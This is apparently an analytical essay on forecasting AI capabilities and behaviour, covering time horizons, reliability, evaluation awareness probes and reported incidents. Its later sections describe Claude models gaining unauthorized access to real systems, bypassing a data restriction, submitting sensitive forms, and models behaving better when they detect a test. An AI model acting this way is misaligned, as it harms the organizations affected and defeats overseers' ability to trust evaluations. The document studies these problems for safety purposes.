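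Tasks that call for judgment are harder still to measure, because no program can score them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff assess the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful, though METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

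This limits elicitation as well as scoring. A tester can't pick the best of ten prompts, or reward good attempts in reinforcement learning, without knowing which outputs are better. When experts need hours to judge one answer, testers can try only a few prompts, and the elicited rate they find may be far below the best possible. Models could therefore have large latent ability at judgment tasks that testers have no good way to detect.

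### Easy questions, right every time

A time horizon describes success half the time, which is useless to someone who needs the work to be right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. Write $h$ for the 50% horizon and $s$ for the steepness of the curve. The chance of success on a task of length $t$, and the horizon at success rate $p$, are then

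$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}, \qquad t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/s}.$$

A fivefold drop in the horizon from 50% to 80% success implies that $s$ is about 0.86. At 99% success, the horizon would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes. This estimate only extrapolates the curve and assumes that the 2025 ratio still holds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

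*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured reliability directly with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

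Much of this drop is the all-or-nothing effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all right 89% of the time. The lowest consistency score was 18.6%, which would correspond to 66% accuracy on each answer. At that accuracy, the chance of getting at least one of four answers right is 98.6%, and the model's actual score on this measure was 98.7%. The errors therefore seem to be scattered almost at random, with few families of questions that a model always fails.

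Nearly all the models can answer nearly all these questions, but some often don't. The difference between the lenient and strict scores ranges from 7.6 points in the most consistent model to 80.1 in the least consistent. On easy questions, the gap is narrowest in the strongest models, as it was when the Qwen models answered reworded school mathematics problems. Developers don't publish these models' sizes, so the result supports a trend with capability but only indirectly supports a trend with size.

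Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But small error rates accumulate over repeated use. Someone who asks 20 questions, each with a 97% chance of a correct answer, has only a 54% chance of getting all 20 right.

Thinking longer helped much less on questions about images than on text, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The lenient scores show that the models can read these pictures correctly, but thinking longer isn't an effective way to make them do so consistently.

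### Real work inside the companies

Performance in ordinary work is also lower than time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its agents do on tasks from its own employees. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

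In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact factors deserve little weight because Naam converted a combined benchmark score into a horizon rather than running the same models on METR's tasks, and because employees may assign some tasks that no one could complete. The direction is still believable, since METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score.

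Part of the shortfall is probably latent ability. An agent that fails because nobody told it how a company's code is organized might succeed with two more paragraphs in the prompt. Another part must be real inability, and the internal success rates don't separate the two. A company could separate them by rerunning failed tasks with the background that an experienced employee has, and rerunning a control group unchanged to account for luck.

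### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Unlike an ordinary machine, a model may recognize a test and behave better during it, which makes unwanted behavior harder to forecast. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it matters for forecasts if the model also acts on the difference.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of the requests it takes for ordinary use and never in those it takes for tests. It recognizes a real test with probability $a$ and mistakes ordinary use for a test with probability $b$. Then

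$$\frac{\text{rate in use}}{\text{rate in tests}} = \frac{r(1-b)}{r(1-a)} = \frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

If a model misbehaves only when it thinks a request is real, and it correctly identifies 77% of tests and 77% of real requests, it would misbehave about three times as often in use as in tests. At 99% accuracy, it would misbehave 99 times as often. The error from moderate awareness is therefore tolerable, but near-perfect awareness could make a test worthless.

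Whether this ability grows predictably with size is in dispute. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported that it follows a power law in models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a probe for each layer of the network. With $\bar{h}_{\text{test}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{use}}$ for the average activations in 203 pairs of contrasting examples, the probe is the direction

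$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{use}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{use}} \rVert}.$$

Chaudhary and colleagues then scored 400 other prompts by how far their activations pointed along $v$. From these scores they computed AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 means the probe can't separate the two kinds. For each model, they kept the layer where AUROC was furthest from 0.5.

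Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to the same test prompts, but with more sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. To compare the two results, we can convert AUROC into the accuracy that a probe would reach with the best cutoff,

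$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that both kinds of prompt have bell-shaped scores with the same spread.

| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy this implies (%) | Accuracy of the model's own answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 65 | 56.0 | 9 |
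| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 72 | 49.2 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 72 | 47.5 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 64 | 59.0 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 69 | 61.5 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 67 | 58.8 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 69 | 77.0 | −8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61 | 61.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 56 | 50.7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 79 | 50.8 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 64 | 51.5 | 13 |

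As model size increases in Qwen 2.5, the internal signal measured by the probe rises, drops at 7B and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it declines with every increase in size. The signal is usually stronger than the model's own answers, but the gap between them doesn't change with size in the same way across model families. Within Qwen, the gap is widest in the smaller models, whose answers are no better than chance. In Gemma 2, it grows only because the answers get worse faster than the signal does. Llama 3.2 1B has the widest gap of any model, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

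The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family both tested, and neither found a steady increase in it. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its pattern looked anomalous and earlier work had suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Manek checked for memorization by giving models the first 60% of a test prompt and asking for the rest. No family reproduced the missing text well, and Qwen did no better than the others. A second check, based on how familiar the text was to each model, also found no sign of memorization. The claim of a general law fails unless there is a better reason to exclude Qwen.

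Even without Qwen, the support for the law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues mention 15 models but list only ten outside the Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. They report no exponent or measure of how well the curve fits. Changing the chat template for the GPT-OSS model substantially changed its score. Their data may still show a real increase in some families, and their models go up to 70 billion parameters, while Manek's stop at 32 billion.

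Both studies also pick the best layer using the same prompts they report results on, so a network with more layers has more chances of a high score by luck. That alone could produce a slight upward trend with model size.

It is also doubtful that the probe always measures awareness. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the signal was strongest in the first of 48 layers, where Manek's probe reads the input before the model has combined any words. There, the probe can detect only which words a prompt contains. Manek suggests that larger models may recognize the context of a test earlier in processing, but a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts would explain the result just as well.

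Neither study measured whether models behave differently when they detect a test. To find out, researchers could strengthen or suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then count the unwanted actions it takes during a safety test. If suppressing the signal led to more unwanted actions, the original test underestimated how often the model would take them in use.

### Unwanted actions on real websites

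Recent incidents at Anthropic show that a developer can miss such actions even after they have happened. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In some, it submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and in others it got around a restriction on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

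Anthropic considers an earlier set of incidents much more serious. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in four security tests. Anthropic found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch containing the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

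Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do such a thing, so this rate is a poor forecast of how often a model would do it in similar circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security challenge, with internet access deliberately provided and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. The two figures don't measure the same rate, because the models and tasks differ, but they show how strongly the result depends on what a tester counts as an opportunity.

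Earlier tests had predicted the kind of behavior seen in the incidents, but not where it would occur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.

The four security tests also raise a concern about evaluation awareness beyond the usual one, which is that a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being watched, making test results too optimistic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. A model that takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real can do damage during the test itself, and it may do the same in ordinary use if it mistakes a real system for an exercise.

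### When results from small models carry over

Developers would like to forecast how large models will behave by testing small ones, which is cheaper, but these forecasts can be badly wrong. In the case of evaluation awareness, a researcher who tested only the 0.5B and 3B Qwen models and fitted a power law to the distance of AUROC from 0.5 would have forecast an AUROC of 0.95 for the 32B model. Manek measured 0.73. Testing the 1.5B model as well would have given little warning of the error, because its result was almost the same as the 3B model's.

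Forecasts of capability have been more accurate when the quantity changes smoothly and the forecast covers a small increase in scale. Snell and colleagues forecast across at most about a fourfold increase in compute, and their forecasts worked partly because fine-tuning the small models revealed progress that prompting could not yet show. In both model families that Debevc and colleagues tested, stated political views also moved further from the default with every increase in size, so someone who tested only the small models would have correctly predicted the direction of the trend in the large ones.

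Results from small models are much less likely to hold for larger ones if the small models don't show the behavior at all. In the tests by Schreiber and Goldstein, training on insecure code consistently caused broad misalignment only in models above about 200 billion parameters, so finding none in a 4-billion-parameter model would have been falsely reassuring. Even a clear trend can break if post-training changes between sizes, as the effect of preference training on faithful summaries suggests. Predicting a large model's propensity from small models therefore requires giving them the same post-training, with data that rewards the same behavior, and the large model still needs its own test.

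Before relying on a trend, a developer can check it by forecasting the result of the largest model already tested, using only the smaller models, and comparing the forecast with the actual result. If the forecast is wrong, the developer has no good reason to trust the trend for a model ten times larger. Outside researchers can run this check on open model families but seldom on frontier ones, because developers rarely release the smaller versions they trained.
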